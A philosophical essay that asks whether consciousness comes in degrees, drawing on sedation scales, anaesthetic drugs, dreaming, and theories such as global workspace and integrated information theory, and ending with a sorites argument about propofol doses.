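# Can consciousness come in degrees? Evidence from drowsiness, sedation, anaesthesia and morphine

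## What "weakly conscious" can mean

A degree of consciousness is an amount of consciousness, which could differ between creatures, or in one person between morning and night. Philosophers disagree about whether consciousness comes in amounts. Much of the everyday case that it does rests on people who are drowsy, sedated, partly anaesthetised or on morphine. Doctors and relatives call these people weakly or barely conscious, which sounds natural. But the phrase covers several different conditions, so it is easy to mistake evidence about one for evidence about another.

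Take a woman on a hospital trolley while an anaesthetic takes effect. She answers the anaesthetist slowly, then needs to hear each question twice. The voices around her run together. Shortly before she stops answering altogether, a nurse remarks that she is "only weakly conscious". The nurse could mean any of four things:

- She is less awake. Her eyes keep closing, and it takes a louder voice or a hand on the shoulder to get a response. Call this the wakefulness reading.
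- She is conscious of less, or less vividly. A minute ago she could make out words and feel the cold rail of the trolley, and now there is a murmur and not much besides. This is the contents reading, "contents" being whatever a person is conscious of at a given moment.
- She has less of consciousness itself, as a half-empty tank has less water. This is the amount reading, and it is the only one on which she has a lower degree of consciousness in the strict sense.
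- It is indeterminate whether she is conscious. There may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald, and in the same way there may be no fact about whether she is having any experience. This is the borderline reading. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, defends the existence of such cases.

The wakefulness and contents readings are uncontroversial. The philosopher Peter Carruthers accepts both but rejects the amount reading. In *The Negative Semantic Argument* (2020), he uses the same example of a patient on a hospital trolley. He grants that she can be only partly awake, and that as the drug takes hold she may be conscious of nothing but "an indeterminate mumble of voices". But he says that hearing an indeterminate mumble is definitely like something, so the patient is having experience just as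 much as the surgeon is, even though she is drowsy and her experience is thin. He presents this as a point about what it makes sense to say, not as a discovery about brains. Lee and Mankowitz (2026) dispute that point in *The Gradability of 'Conscious'*, arguing that "more conscious" does make sense.

The difference between these readings is clearest in dreams. A woman having a vivid dream is asleep, so on the wakefulness reading she is much less conscious than the patient who still mumbles answers on the trolley. On the contents reading she may be far more conscious, since her dream has streets, faces and fear in it. Sleep alone doesn't show how much she is experiencing, because another sleeper who is just as hard to wake may feel nothing at all. Scientific American's *New Technique Seeks to Measure Consciousness* describes telling these two sleepers apart as the test for any "consciousness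 meter".

Anaesthetics produce the same combination. *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* (Chauhan and Khan, 2026) describes a study in which every participant who woke from ketamine anaesthesia reported long, vivid dreams unconnected with their surroundings. Participants given propofol or xenon, two other anaesthetics, reported none. People can only report such dreams afterwards, so some of the dreaming may have happened as they woke. Dreaming under anaesthesia is well documented. Sikka, Hu and Heifets (2026), in *Dreaming during anaesthesia*, found 157 studies of it, the earliest from 1921, with 87,866 participants in total, though the share who recalled a dream varied widely.

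Conversely, a night watchman in a dark, silent room can be wide awake and conscious of very little.

None of this settles whether the dreamer has more of consciousness itself than the woman on the trolley. The dreamer's richer contents might be a sign that she does, or they might only mean that she experiences more things. To make progress, we have to specify what "more consciousness" would be more of, apart from contents.

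### Experience, wakefulness and report

The amount and borderline readings concern what philosophers call phenomenal consciousness, or "experience". A creature is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that creature, and a mental state is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it. This wording comes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel in 1974.

The Open University's *Introducing consciousness* explains phenomenal consciousness through the example of a patient coming round after dental surgery. The patient's sense organs start registering stimuli again, signals pass between brain regions, and the brain identifies the dentist's face. An outside observer with good enough instruments could follow all of that. But the patient also sees a dazzling light, tastes metal and feels a stab of panic. Each of these experiences feels a certain way to the patient,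 and this felt side is phenomenal consciousness, which a rock or the dentist's chair presumably lacks.

Wakefulness is different from consciousness. In *The Light & the Room*, Lee points out that someone who is dreaming, paralysed or dazed might not be awake, respond to her surroundings or be aware of herself, and yet there could still be some way it feels to be her. Wakefulness and consciousness may well be closely connected in the brain, but a drug could in principle change one a good deal and the other hardly at all.

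Experience also differs from availability for report and action. Information is available in this sense when the brain can use it in speech, decision or movement. The two ordinarily occur together, so a person who feels a pain can also say so and act on it. The Open University's standard example of one without the other is blindsight. People with blindsight have healthy eyes but damage to the visual areas of the brain, and they sincerely say that they see nothing across large parts of the visual field. When an experimenter asks them to guess where an object in that region is, they usually guess correctly. The information is available for guessing, apparently without any experience of seeing. However, the only evidence that the experience is missing is what the patients say, and sedated people are much less reliable witnesses than these patients. Conversely, a dreamer has plenty of experience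 but usually cannot tell anyone about it during the dream.

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, proposed keeping "consciousness" for experience and using "awareness" for the ability to detect things, report them and control behaviour. He criticised papers that begin with the mystery of experience and end with a theory of how people report things. Research on sedation risks the same confusion. A team that records the dose at which volunteers stop answering has measured responsiveness, and it needs a further argument to conclude anything about experience.

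### "How much?" and "why any at all?"

Chalmers divides the questions about consciousness into easy ones and a hard one. The easy ones concern what a mind or brain does, such as how it tells stimuli apart, brings information together, reports on its own states and focuses attention. They also include the difference between wakefulness and sleep. He expects the details to take a century or two to work out, but calls these questions easy because scientists know that finding the mechanism that performs each function would answer them. Being awake, on his account, just means being receptive to information from the environment and able to use it to direct behaviour. Someone who accepted a complete explanation of how the brain does this, but insisted that wakefulness was still a mystery, would have misunderstood the word.

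Experience doesn't seem to work that way. Even with a full account of how the patient's brain picks out the anaesthetist's voice from the beeping of a monitor, recognises the question and moves her lips to answer, one could still ask, without any confusion about words, why hearing the voice feels like anything. Chalmers calls this the hard problem: "Why is the performance of these functions accompanied by experience?" By contrast, he argues, once biologists had shown how DNA stores hereditary information and passes it on, there was no further question of why DNA was also a gene.

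Some philosophers deny that experience would remain unexplained once we had explained everything else about a mind. Carruthers, for example, says that if we knew everything about a mind's functions, representations and neurons, we would know all there was to know about it. One can state the hard problem clearly without siding with Chalmers against Carruthers.

The four readings involve the hard problem to different degrees. If "weakly conscious" means less awake, then explaining how a sedative makes people weakly conscious is one of Chalmers's easy problems. The contents reading is partly easy too, because a mechanism could explain why less information about the room reaches the parts of the brain that control speech. The hard problem comes up only when someone asks why the information that does get through should feel like anything.

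Suppose anaesthetists one day had a perfect chart of how much experience patients have at each dose of propofol, with a curve that ran smoothly down to zero. The chart would be enormously useful in an operating theatre, but it would not explain why patients have any experience at all.

Chalmers makes the same complaint about a real theory. In 1990 Francis Crick and Christof Koch proposed that oscillations in the cortex at 35 to 75 hertz are the basis of consciousness. Chalmers argues that even if these oscillations accompany experience, the theory doesn't explain why they should give rise to it. The same question arises for a small amount of experience, such as a faint ache, as for a terrible pain. The hard problem would also be unchanged if consciousness turned out to be simply present or absent, with no degrees.

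The independence is not perfect in both directions. For Lee, to be more conscious is to have more of whatever consciousness is, and since nobody yet knows what exactly it is, nobody can yet be sure whether some creatures have more of it. A solution to the hard problem might therefore answer the question about amounts along the way. An answer about amounts gives much less help in return. (Whether the effects of drugs tell us anything about how mind and body are related is a larger argument, and it needs the evidence first.)

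### The light and the room

People often describe being conscious as having the lights on inside. Lee thinks this is a good metaphor, but he points out that consciousness could be either the light or the whole lit room.

If it is the light, "consciousness" means what makes an entity feel some way at all, which Lee calls subjectivity. If it is the room, "consciousness" means what it feels like to be that entity, which he calls phenomenal character. Anything that has one has the other, since a light is on if and only if it lights something up. But they are different properties, because you and I could be exactly alike in what makes each of us conscious but differ in what it is like to be us.

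Global workspace theory makes the difference more concrete. According to the theory, to be conscious is to have a central store in the brain whose information many other systems, such as memory and reasoning, can use. The light corresponds to this workspace, and the room corresponds to the workspace together with whatever is in it.

As the anaesthetic takes hold, the patient on the trolley stops hearing separate words, then stops feeling the rail. These losses change what the patient experiences, but they don't show whether the patient is also becoming less conscious. Lee uses a comparison with trees to warn against inferring degrees of consciousness from such changes. Trees vary in height, age and number of leaves, but a tall oak is no more a tree than a short one. Likewise, experiences can be more or less intense, vivid or complex without consciousness itself coming in degrees.

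Lee concludes that talk of degrees of consciousness is best understood as talk about the light in the room. Letting the room's size stand for the amount of consciousness might seem to rescue the inference, but he points out that an unlit room has a size too. A creature with no experience would then have a positive amount of consciousness, which is hard to make sense of.

He also distinguishes the amount reading from the borderline reading, which people often confuse. Some things have more mass than others, but whether a thing has mass at all is never a matter of degree. Similarly, a very dim light is definitely on. So if the woman on the trolley had only a little feeling left, she would definitely be conscious, even if no doctor could find out. Doctors sometimes call a patient's consciousness "borderline" when they merely can't tell whether she has any. The borderline reading requires that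 there be no fact about whether she is conscious.

A blurred experience isn't a borderline case of consciousness either. Lee observes that an impressionist painting can show a haystack imprecisely even though the paint has a precise position on the canvas. By the same reasoning, a patient who hears a mumble is definitely having an experience, though its content is imprecise.

Lee does not say whether the light can be dimmed, and the metaphor can't settle the question. The amount reading is easy to picture because lamps can be dimmed, but that is weak evidence that it is true of anyone.

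### What clinicians measure

Doctors have a four-level scale for patients like the woman on the trolley. The American Society of Anesthesiologists approved it in 1999 and last amended it in October 2024. Ipas' *Clinical Updates in Reproductive Health* reprints the full text.

| Level | Response | Airway | Breathing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal sedation | Normal response to speech | Unaffected | Unaffected |
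| Moderate sedation ("conscious sedation") | Purposeful response to speech or touch | Needs no help | Adequate |
| Deep sedation | Purposeful response after repeated or painful stimulation | May need help | May be inadequate |
| General anaesthesia | Unarousable, even with a painful stimulus | Often needs help | Frequently inadequate |

The Society describes moderate and deep sedation as a "depression of consciousness" and general anaesthesia as a "loss of consciousness", but everything in its table can be observed at the bedside. Even "purposeful" has a behavioural test, since pulling away from a painful stimulus by reflex does not count. This suits the scale's purpose, because sedation can go deeper than intended, and staff must then keep the patient breathing and bring her back to the planned level. The scale therefore grades consciousness in the wakefulness sense, along with breathing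 and circulation. The Society's "continuum" of sedation is a continuum of those things, and it does not measure how much the patient experiences.

The word "continuum" can mislead in research too. In Scientific American's *Consciousness Is a Continuum, and Scientists Are Starting to Measure It*, the anaesthesiologists Christian Guay and Emery Brown write that consciousness is not simply on or off and can include a range of states, such as being in touch with one's surroundings, as in most of waking life, or cut off from them, as in a dream. These are different kinds of overall conscious condition, which philosophers call global states. The philosopher Andy McKilliam gives alert wakefulness, dreaming, dreamless sleep, mild anaesthesia and coma as examples. Ranking such states from less conscious to more requires a further argument. *General Anesthesia*, a review of what anaesthetics can teach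 about consciousness, drops the idea of a single depth. On its account, a drug removes some elements of consciousness and leaves others, depending on the drug, its concentration and how strongly the surgery is stimulating the patient.

Anaesthesia researchers use separate terms for responsiveness, consciousness and recall. Chauhan and Khan define responsiveness as overt behavioural reaction, and consciousness as subjective experience of any kind. Connected consciousness is experience of the surroundings, such as hearing the surgeon talk. Disconnected consciousness is experience without awareness of the surroundings, such as dreaming. A person with neither is unconscious. Recall is the later memory of an experience.

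Each of these can be missing while another remains. According to *Cellular and Microcircuit Mechanisms of Anesthetic Disruption of Conscious-State Organization*, a patient can answer a command only if she perceives the words, is aroused enough to act, selects an action and has a working path from brain to muscle. If she lies still, any of these may have failed. Surgeons often need a muscle relaxant, which completely blocks the path from brain to muscle, so a patient who has received one can be fully aware of the operation but unable to move. *Mechanisms Underlying Disorders of Consciousness* gives this rare accident as the clearest illustration that unresponsive people may be conscious.

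A later report depends on memory working both during the event and after it, so a patient who remembers nothing may have felt nothing, or may have felt something and kept no memory of it. In *Are we really unconscious in "unconscious" states?*, Nilsen, Juel and colleagues (2022) therefore count both behaviour and people's own reports as unreliable signs of unconsciousness. These are the two main kinds of evidence, which is why much of the research is designed to get round the weaknesses of one or the other.

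### The drugs

Five drugs supply most of the evidence, and they do not all push people down the same slope.

Propofol is the most common drug for general anaesthesia. It strengthens the effect of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory chemical signal. Because it acts so fast, the American Society of Anesthesiologists, in guidance first approved in 2004, recommends that patients on it receive the care appropriate to deep sedation even when only moderate sedation is planned. Midazolam, a relative of Valium, also acts through GABA. Clinical Anesthesia Procedures' *Non-Operating Room Anesthesia* lists it among the usual drugs for moderate sedation. It interferes with memory formation, so patients may talk during a procedure and remember none of it. Dexmedetomidine acts through the brain's sleep pathways and produces brain waves much like those of non-REM sleep (the stages of sleep without rapid eye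 movements), but lightly sedated patients remain easy to rouse and may stay connected to their surroundings throughout.

Ketamine blocks a receptor for glutamate, the brain's main excitatory signal. By Chauhan and Khan's approximate figures, it relieves pain at 0.1 to 0.5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, makes people feel detached from their bodies and surroundings at 0.5 to 1, and makes them unresponsive at 1 to 2. Higher doses of propofol move a patient towards unconsciousness, but Chauhan and Khan write that higher doses of ketamine characteristically move her towards disconnection, in which she still has experiences. Two unresponsive patients can therefore both be at the bottom of the Society's scale while one feels nothing and the other is dreaming.

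Doctors give morphine, an opioid, for pain, but it can also make people drowsy, so a patient may be weakly conscious in the sense of being half asleep. Or she may be wide awake and still feel the pain but no longer mind it much. In that case, it is not obvious that any of the four readings describes her.

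## Whether one state can be more conscious than another

Medicine has long graded consciousness by level. McKilliam (2020), in *What is a global state of consciousness?*, traces the practice to bedside scales for people with brain injuries. Doctors using one of these, the Glasgow Coma Scale, score how a patient opens her eyes, moves and speaks, and how her pupils react. A patient who gives a thumbs-up when asked scores higher for movement than one who moves only in response to pain. Doctors use the total score to place her in a range from coma to normal wakefulness. One might naturally suppose that a patient higher in this range has more consciousness.

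In 2016 Tim Bayne, Jakob Hohwy and Adrian Owen argued in *Are There Levels of Consciousness?* that it is a mistake to rank states as more or less conscious. They objected that being conscious is all-or-nothing, so nobody can be more conscious than anyone else, and that states such as dreaming and light sedation differ in too many ways to fit on a single scale. Lee has replied to both objections well enough that the answer now depends mostly on what consciousness is.

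### Having a point of view

Bayne, Hohwy and Owen hold that being conscious requires having a subjective point of view, and that a creature either has one or doesn't. They compare this with membership of the United Nations, where China has far more influence than Tuvalu but isn't more of a member. In the same way, the surgeon is conscious of more than the sedated woman and can do more with what she is conscious of, but both have a point of view and neither has one to a greater degree.

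When the paper came out, Medical Xpress' *Changing our understanding of consciousness* (2016) quoted Hohwy as saying, "You're always either conscious or not conscious." After that, he said, it is a matter of how much you are conscious of and what you are doing with it. On this view, the doctors of a brain-injured patient should ask whether she hears her family's voices at the bedside or only unintelligible noise, rather than how conscious she is. They may need brain imaging to find out what she hears.

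Lee (2023), in *Degrees of Consciousness*, replies that a property can be all-or-nothing and still come in amounts, as mass does. So even if everyone either has a point of view or lacks one, some people might have more consciousness than others. The objection works only if having a point of view is like membership of the United Nations, which doesn't come in amounts, rather than like mass. The comparison with the United Nations assumes this without giving a reason, though the comparison with mass doesn't prove that points of view do come in amounts.

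Lopez Lopez (2024), in *Degrees of Attention and Degrees of Consciousness*, shows where the gap is by setting a second argument beside the one from points of view:

- Consciousness requires a point of view. Points of view do not come in degrees. So consciousness does not come in degrees.
- Consciousness requires attention. Attention comes in degrees. So consciousness comes in degrees.

The arguments have the same form and reach opposite conclusions, so they can't both be sound, and Lopez Lopez treats both as inconclusive. Both arguments are flawed because a thing needn't share the structure of what it requires. For example, voting requires a minimum age, and age comes in degrees, but a sixty-year-old's vote is no more of a vote than a twenty-year-old's.

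The inference would work if being conscious were the same thing as having a point of view, and Bayne, Hohwy and Owen could say that it is. Lopez Lopez mentions two ways to resist this. First, some philosophers think that some very simple experiences, and some drug experiences in which the sense of self dissolves, involve no obvious point of view. Second, points of view might themselves come in degrees. A creature that is aware of itself only in a primitive way, without concepts, arguably has less of a point of view than a reflective adult. Both suggestions are controversial, but they show that it is a substantial claim to say points of view are all-or-nothing.

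McKilliam argues by analogy with colour that consciousness does not come in degrees. Anything coloured has a particular colour, such as fire-engine red, and the drabbest beige is as much a colour as that red is. When people say that Bob's shirt is more colourful than Jane's, they mean that it is brighter or more saturated. Similarly, anyone who is conscious is conscious in a particular way, such as tasting pineapple, seeing a face or hearing a murmur.

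However, mass fits this pattern too. Anything that has mass has some particular mass, such as five kilograms. A feather and a brick both have mass, but the brick has more. Unlike red, green and blue, masses can be ordered from less to more. So McKilliam's comparison leaves open whether ways of being conscious are more like colours or more like masses.

### "More conscious" in English

Carruthers disagrees with Lee and Mankowitz about whether "more conscious" makes sense, and their dispute depends on grammar. Lee and Mankowitz argue that "conscious", in the sense of having experience, is sometimes a gradable adjective. Gradable adjectives can be used with words like "more" and "slightly", and they stand for something that comes in amounts.

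More specifically, they classify "conscious" as a minimal-standard adjective, like "wet". Any amount of water makes a towel wet, and one wet towel can be wetter than another. "Tall" works differently, because everyone has some height and most people aren't tall. If "conscious" is like "wet", any amount of consciousness makes someone conscious, and there can still be more or less of it.

This greatly weakens Carruthers's example of the patient who hears only a mumble. She is definitely having an experience, just as a slightly wet towel is definitely wet. If "conscious" is a minimal-standard adjective, she would be definitely conscious however little consciousness she had left, so the example doesn't show whether consciousness comes in amounts.

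Some related phrases do sound wrong. Nobody says that there is "more something it is like" to be the surgeon than to be her patient. Sceptics cite sentences like this as evidence against degrees of consciousness, and Lee and Mankowitz reply to this argument. They also point out that those who think "more conscious" makes sense must explain why some careful philosophers hear it as nonsense, while those who think it doesn't must explain why so many scientists use it without noticing anything wrong.

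Even if Lee and Mankowitz are right about the word, it doesn't follow that people differ in how much consciousness they have. Astrologers can speak intelligibly of one planet having more influence on a marriage than another, though planets don't influence marriages. But if the linguistic argument is right, we can't dismiss degrees of consciousness before looking at the facts.

### Dreaming against light sedation

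It is not obvious whether a lightly sedated woman is more conscious than a dreaming one. The sedated woman knows roughly where she is, while the dreamer has a richer experience but hasn't noticed that the street she is walking down is in the wrong city. Bayne, Hohwy and Owen think the question needn't have an answer, and they propose replacing the single scale of levels of consciousness with several dimensions.

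One of their dimensions is content gating, or what kinds of content a person can experience in a given state. A sedated person might hear a voice but not take in the meaning of a long sentence. Another is functional availability, or what the person can do with the contents of her experience, such as reason about them, remember them or act on them. A state can be high on one dimension and low on the other, as in dreaming, where a person experiences plenty of content but can do very little with it.

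Other writers have added to the list. *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2024) lists ten dimensions that Walter proposed. Three concern content: sensory richness, the representation of whole objects, and understanding of meaning. The other seven are functional and include reasoning, control of attention, vigilance and forming memories.

A small example shows what happens to rankings when there are several dimensions. The scores below, out of ten, are fictitious.

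| State | Sensory richness | Control of attention | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alertness | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Light sedation | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Dreaming | 8 | 2 | 3 |

Suppose one state outranks another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on at least one. Alertness then outranks both light sedation and dreaming. But neither of those two outranks the other, because dreaming scores higher on sensory richness and lower on everything else. Mathematicians call this kind of ranking a partial order. Its rankings can be fragile. For example, if an exceptionally vivid dream scored 10 for sensory richness, alertness would no longer outrank dreaming.

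*Whole-brain models to explore altered states of consciousness from the bottom up* (2020) similarly concludes that some pairs of real altered states can be ordered, but that for other pairs the comparison is doubtful or even meaningless. Its examples are dreaming, psychedelic states and the states that expert meditators reach.

We could rank the two states by adding up their scores. Light sedation scores 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 and dreaming scores 8 + 2 + 3 = 13, so the sedated woman would count as more conscious. But if sensory richness counts double, she scores 19 and the dreamer scores 21. It is hard to see what could justify choosing one set of weights over the other.

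A deeper difficulty affects even the comparison between alertness and light sedation. Fortier-Davy and Millière, in *The multi-dimensional approach to drug-induced states*, accept that states of consciousness differ along many dimensions, but they question what this implies about degrees. Suppose Alice is richer and taller than Bob and has higher blood pressure. She ranks higher on all three dimensions, but there is no overall quantity of which she has more. Suppose instead that she is much happier than Bob and in much better mental health, but finds slightly less meaning in life. It then makes sense to say that she has more well-being overall, even though Bob ranks higher on one dimension.

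A table of scores can't settle whether consciousness has degrees until we know whether its dimensions measure parts of a single quantity. If the dimensions are unrelated, like wealth, height and blood pressure, then alertness could score higher than sedation on all of them without being a more conscious state. If they are like the parts of well-being, we can combine them and say that one state is more conscious than another, perhaps even when comparing dreaming with sedation.

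Lee answers the ranking objection with the example of size. A wardrobe is bigger than a shoebox, but there may be no fact about whether a long plank is bigger than a squat crate, unless someone decides that only length or only volume counts. Size still comes in degrees. Health and athleticism are similar. So even if dreaming and light sedation can't be ranked against each other, other pairs of states might be.

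He also suspects that people confuse the light with the room when they argue that consciousness has no degrees because it has many dimensions. What it is like to be someone can vary in countless ways, just as a room can be furnished in countless ways, but it doesn't follow that the light varies in countless ways. Even if the light varied in two ways, say in brightness and in the width of its beam, there could still be more or less illumination overall.

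I think this reply succeeds, but it defends less than a doctor might want. A clinical scale ranks every patient above, below or level with every other patient. If consciousness is like size, some pairs of patients can't be ranked this way, even with better instruments.

The effects of drugs make it look even less plausible that conscious states can be ranked on a single scale. Bayne and Olivia Carter argued in 2018 that psychedelics improve some aspects of perception while impairing attention, memory and abstract thought. Fortier-Davy and Millière add that one drug can produce quite different states. Moderate doses of LSD may enrich what people see, but one person who took a very large dose reported, "I could barely see anything". A person's awareness of their body can also increase and then fade within minutes on the same dose.

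### What would count as an amount of consciousness

Lee's replies show that consciousness could come in degrees. To find out whether it does, we need to be able to tell an amount of consciousness from an amount of something else that experiences have, such as loudness. Lee proposes three criteria, which he calls threshold, difference and similarity. Let D be any property that comes in amounts, and let D(x) be the amount of it that x has. The criteria then come to roughly this:

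- Threshold: x is conscious if and only if D(x) > 0. Anything with some D is conscious, and anything with none isn't.
- Difference: if D(x) ≠ D(y), then x and y differ in consciousness. A change in D has to be a change in consciousness itself, and not only in something that accompanies it.
- Similarity: if |D(x) − D(y)| < |D(x) − D(z)|, then, other things being equal, x is more like y than like z in consciousness. Closer amounts of D make for closer resemblance.

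Kilograms pass the corresponding tests for mass. A thing has mass if and only if it has more than zero kilograms, things with different numbers of kilograms differ in mass, and a five-kilogram cat is closer in mass to a six-kilogram cat than to a horse. In Lee's comparison with trees, height fails two of the tests. It fails the threshold test because lampposts also have height, and it fails the difference test because a change in a tree's height is not a change in its being a tree.

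A more intense experience may not be a more conscious one. An agonising pain seems to take over a person's mind in a way that a faint itch doesn't, but intensity passes the difference test only if the agony is more of an experience than the itch is. The agony might instead be just as much an experience, but of something much worse. The threshold test is also a problem if "intensity" means the strength of a signal in the brain, because the brain can process quite strong signals that the person never experiences.

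Vividness has the same weakness, and it also gives odd results when applied to a whole person. McKilliam discusses a proposal to define someone's level of consciousness by the clearest thing she is experiencing. Imagine a patient in a vegetative state who has one crystal-clear pain and nothing else. On this proposal she is as conscious as an alert person, even though the alert person has many more contents available, can turn her attention from one to another, and can act on them. (When people report only a "slight impression" of something, there is a further problem, because they could mean a faint experience or an ordinary experience of something faint.)

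Intensity and vividness could still be degrees of consciousness. Vividness would meet all three criteria under a theory that being conscious consists in having vivid contents. Applying the criteria therefore requires a theory of consciousness.

### What different theories imply

Lee argues that most theories of consciousness imply that it comes in degrees. This is easiest to see in atomist theories, on which a person's whole experience is made up of small, basic experiences. The number of these basic experiences could serve as D, because having at least one makes a person conscious, and someone with more of them has more of what makes a person conscious.

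On a theory like this, the sedated woman is less conscious once the voices have merged and she can no longer feel the rail, assuming she has lost basic experiences. The contents reading and the amount reading of "weakly conscious" would then describe the same change. Each remaining experience would still be fully an experience, so Carruthers could be right about individual experiences even though the woman as a whole was less conscious. Counting basic experiences is difficult, however, and nobody knows how many there are in seeing a street.

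According to higher-order theories, a person is conscious because she has mental states about her own mental states. For example, she is in pain and is also aware of being in pain. If being conscious consists in having this awareness, and the awareness can be stronger or weaker, then its strength is a good candidate for D. Sedation might weaken the awareness without removing it.

The philosopher William Lycan accepts that awareness comes in degrees but denies that experience does. In IAI's *Does Consciousness Come in Degrees?*, he says an animal has a higher degree of perceptual consciousness, or awareness of the world through the senses, if it takes in more information per second, makes finer distinctions or has more senses. According to Conscious Entities' *degrees of consciousness* (2019), he thinks our awareness of our own mental states also has degrees, partly because we can give a state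 more or less attention, but phenomenal consciousness, or experience, does not.

Lycan's reason is that wherever there is any degree of awareness of one's own state, there is something it is like to be in that state. Conscious Entities objects that this shows that phenomenal consciousness can be present or absent, but not whether it can vary once it is present. The objection seems right. Lycan describes what looks very like Lee's threshold, since any awareness above zero is enough for experience. We would expect a minimum if experience came in amounts, so he needs another reason to deny that more awareness brings more experience.

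Lopez Lopez suggests that attention partly constitutes consciousness, so that more attention typically brings more consciousness. She grants that the two can't be identical, because attention is sometimes unconscious. If attention merely caused consciousness, more attention wouldn't have to bring more consciousness, just as pressing a doorbell harder needn't make it ring louder. Her argument therefore depends on showing that the connection is closer than cause and effect.

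Global workspace theory is harder to apply. Carruthers, who holds a version of it, says that broadcasting in the human brain is all-or-nothing. The information carried by neural activity becomes available across the brain only if that activity reaches the threshold for "ignition". If experience is just information broadcast in this way, it seems the sedated woman's experience of a murmur can't be half-conscious, because her brain either broadcasts the sound or doesn't.

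But a broadcast that starts suddenly might still vary in reach, getting to many of the systems for memory, speech and reasoning or only some of them. Whether a wider broadcast would mean more consciousness depends on what the theory identifies with consciousness. If any successful broadcast is enough and its reach makes no further difference, there are no degrees. If being conscious consists in making information widely available, then wider availability could be more consciousness. Defenders of the theory need to decide which they mean, because finding a sharp ignition threshold won't settle the question.

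According to Carruthers, the systems that receive the broadcast in an animal resemble those of a human adult only to some extent, and he says much the same of babies. His theory therefore applies to both by degrees. Since he thinks that consciousness itself can't have degrees, he concludes that there is no fact about whether animals or babies are conscious, which raises the separate question of borderline cases. Someone who accepted degrees of consciousness could say instead that a baby is conscious, but less so than an adult.

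### Half as conscious

Degrees of consciousness are central to integrated information theory (IIT). The theory assigns a physical system a number, Φ (phi), which is roughly the information the system generates as a whole beyond what its parts generate separately. A camera sensor may have millions of light detectors, but they work independently, so splitting the sensor in two would lose almost nothing and its Φ is negligible. Neurons in the cortex, by contrast, depend heavily on each other. As Pautz (2015) summarises the theory in *What is Integrated Information Theory a Theory Of?*, a system with a Φ above zero is conscious, and the value of Φ determines how conscious it is.

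The theory includes both a threshold and a scale. Tononi and Koch write in *Consciousness* (2014) that consciousness can increase and decrease as we become alert, drowsy or intoxicated. They accept that a single light detector connected to a one-bit memory would have a tiny amount of experience. They also suggest that there may be a practical threshold below which people report feeling hardly anything, even though their consciousness hasn't reached zero. If so, a patient who truthfully said she had felt nothing under anaesthesia might still have been very slightly conscious.

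Pautz (2019), in *What is the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness?*, asks what a "level of consciousness" is an amount of. If a woman gets drunk and the Φ of her brain halves, then according to IIT her level of consciousness halves too. We can test that prediction only if we have some idea of what "level of consciousness" means apart from Φ. The level must also be a quantity with a true zero, like weight, because halving has no meaning on a scale like Celsius, where 20 degrees isn't twice as warm as 10.

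Pautz goes through the candidates:

- Intensity, as in a rock concert compared with a barely audible noise, and complexity, as in a Paris street compared with a smell of mint. Neither can be what the theory means, because Tononi says that a person staring at a blank wall can be highly conscious.
- Determinacy, meaning how specific the content is. A tomato straight ahead has a definite shape and colour, and one at the edge of vision is vaguer. Sedation may well reduce determinacy. But it has a maximum, since nothing is more specific than a perfectly specific shade, whereas Φ has no maximum. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates can have a Φ as high as you like.
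- Access, meaning how much of the experience the person takes in for thought and action. This also falls in drowsy people, but it has a maximum too, and Aaronson's grid can't think or act at all.
- Repertoire, meaning how many different experiences the system is capable of having. This has no maximum, and some of Tononi's earlier remarks suggest it. But imagine that you lost your sense of smell while looking at a white screen, without noticing. Your repertoire would shrink and your experience would stay the same. A drowsy woman can presumably still experience every colour and smell that she could experience before, and yet Tononi and Koch count her as less conscious.

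He concludes that no one has yet stated a clear theory. Defenders of integrated information theory might as well say that Φ measures the "bling-value" of consciousness. They could reply that the level of consciousness is a further dimension that people can't directly recognise in their own experience. But if our level rises and falls every time we get drowsy or drunk, as Tononi and Koch think, we should have some acquaintance with it.

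On Lee's idea of the light, the level could be the amount of whatever makes a creature feel some way at all, but there is no way to check that amount without already trusting Φ. This is also a practical problem, because nobody can calculate Φ for a whole human brain. Researchers instead use substitutes such as PCI, whose scores they have to compare with something. When a sedated volunteer's score falls, they can check whether she answers, what she remembers and how detailed her experience was, but each of these is either behaviour or an item on Pautz's list.

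Some sympathisers have since claimed less for Φ. *Integrated information theory* (2026) accepts that Φ corresponds to a quantity of consciousness at one moment, but denies that a high Φ alone makes a system more conscious overall. It combines IIT with Bayne, Hohwy and Owen's view that consciousness has many dimensions, so Φ no longer has to rank alertness, sleep and anaesthesia by itself. This makes Aaronson's grid less of a problem for IIT, because the grid might have some quantity of consciousness without being in a richer overall state than a person. It does not answer Pautz, though, because the woman whose Φ has halved still has half as much of something, and we still don't know what that is.

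## Whether there are borderline cases between conscious and unconscious

Even if consciousness comes in degrees, there might be no borderline cases between conscious and unconscious. A woman whose consciousness had halved would still definitely be conscious. If "weakly conscious" means "borderline conscious", then at some stage as she loses consciousness there is no fact about whether she has any experience.

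A word is vague if it has borderline cases. "Bald" and "green" are vague, but "exactly equal to four" isn't, since 3.999 definitely doesn't equal four. The question is whether "conscious" is more like "bald" and "green" or more like "exactly equal to four".

### Four hundred steps of propofol

Suppose an anaesthetist raises the concentration of propofol in the woman's blood from 0 to 4 micrograms per millilitre in 400 equal steps, and waits at each step for her brain to settle. At step 0 she is wide awake. Suppose also that at step 400 she has no experience at all. (Unresponsive patients sometimes dream, so she might need a higher concentration, but then the anaesthetist could simply add more steps.)

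Each step adds only a hundredth of a microgram per millilitre, which seems far too little to make the difference between feeling something and feeling nothing. That suggests the following argument:

1. She has experience at step 0.
2. For every step n before the last, if she has experience at step n, she also has it at step n + 1.
3. So she has experience at step 400.

The conclusion contradicts what we supposed. Philosophers call this a sorites argument, from the Greek word for a heap, because the ancient version removes grains of sand from a heap one at a time. The obvious premise to reject is the second, but in ordinary logic that means accepting that she has experience at some step and none at the next, perhaps at 2.61 micrograms but not at 2.62.

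There are three main ways to respond. One is to accept that there is a last step with experience and hope that research will find it. Another is to accept that there is a last step but deny that anyone could ever know which it is. The third is to say that there is a borderline zone, perhaps from about step 240 to 280, in which there is no fact about whether she has experience.

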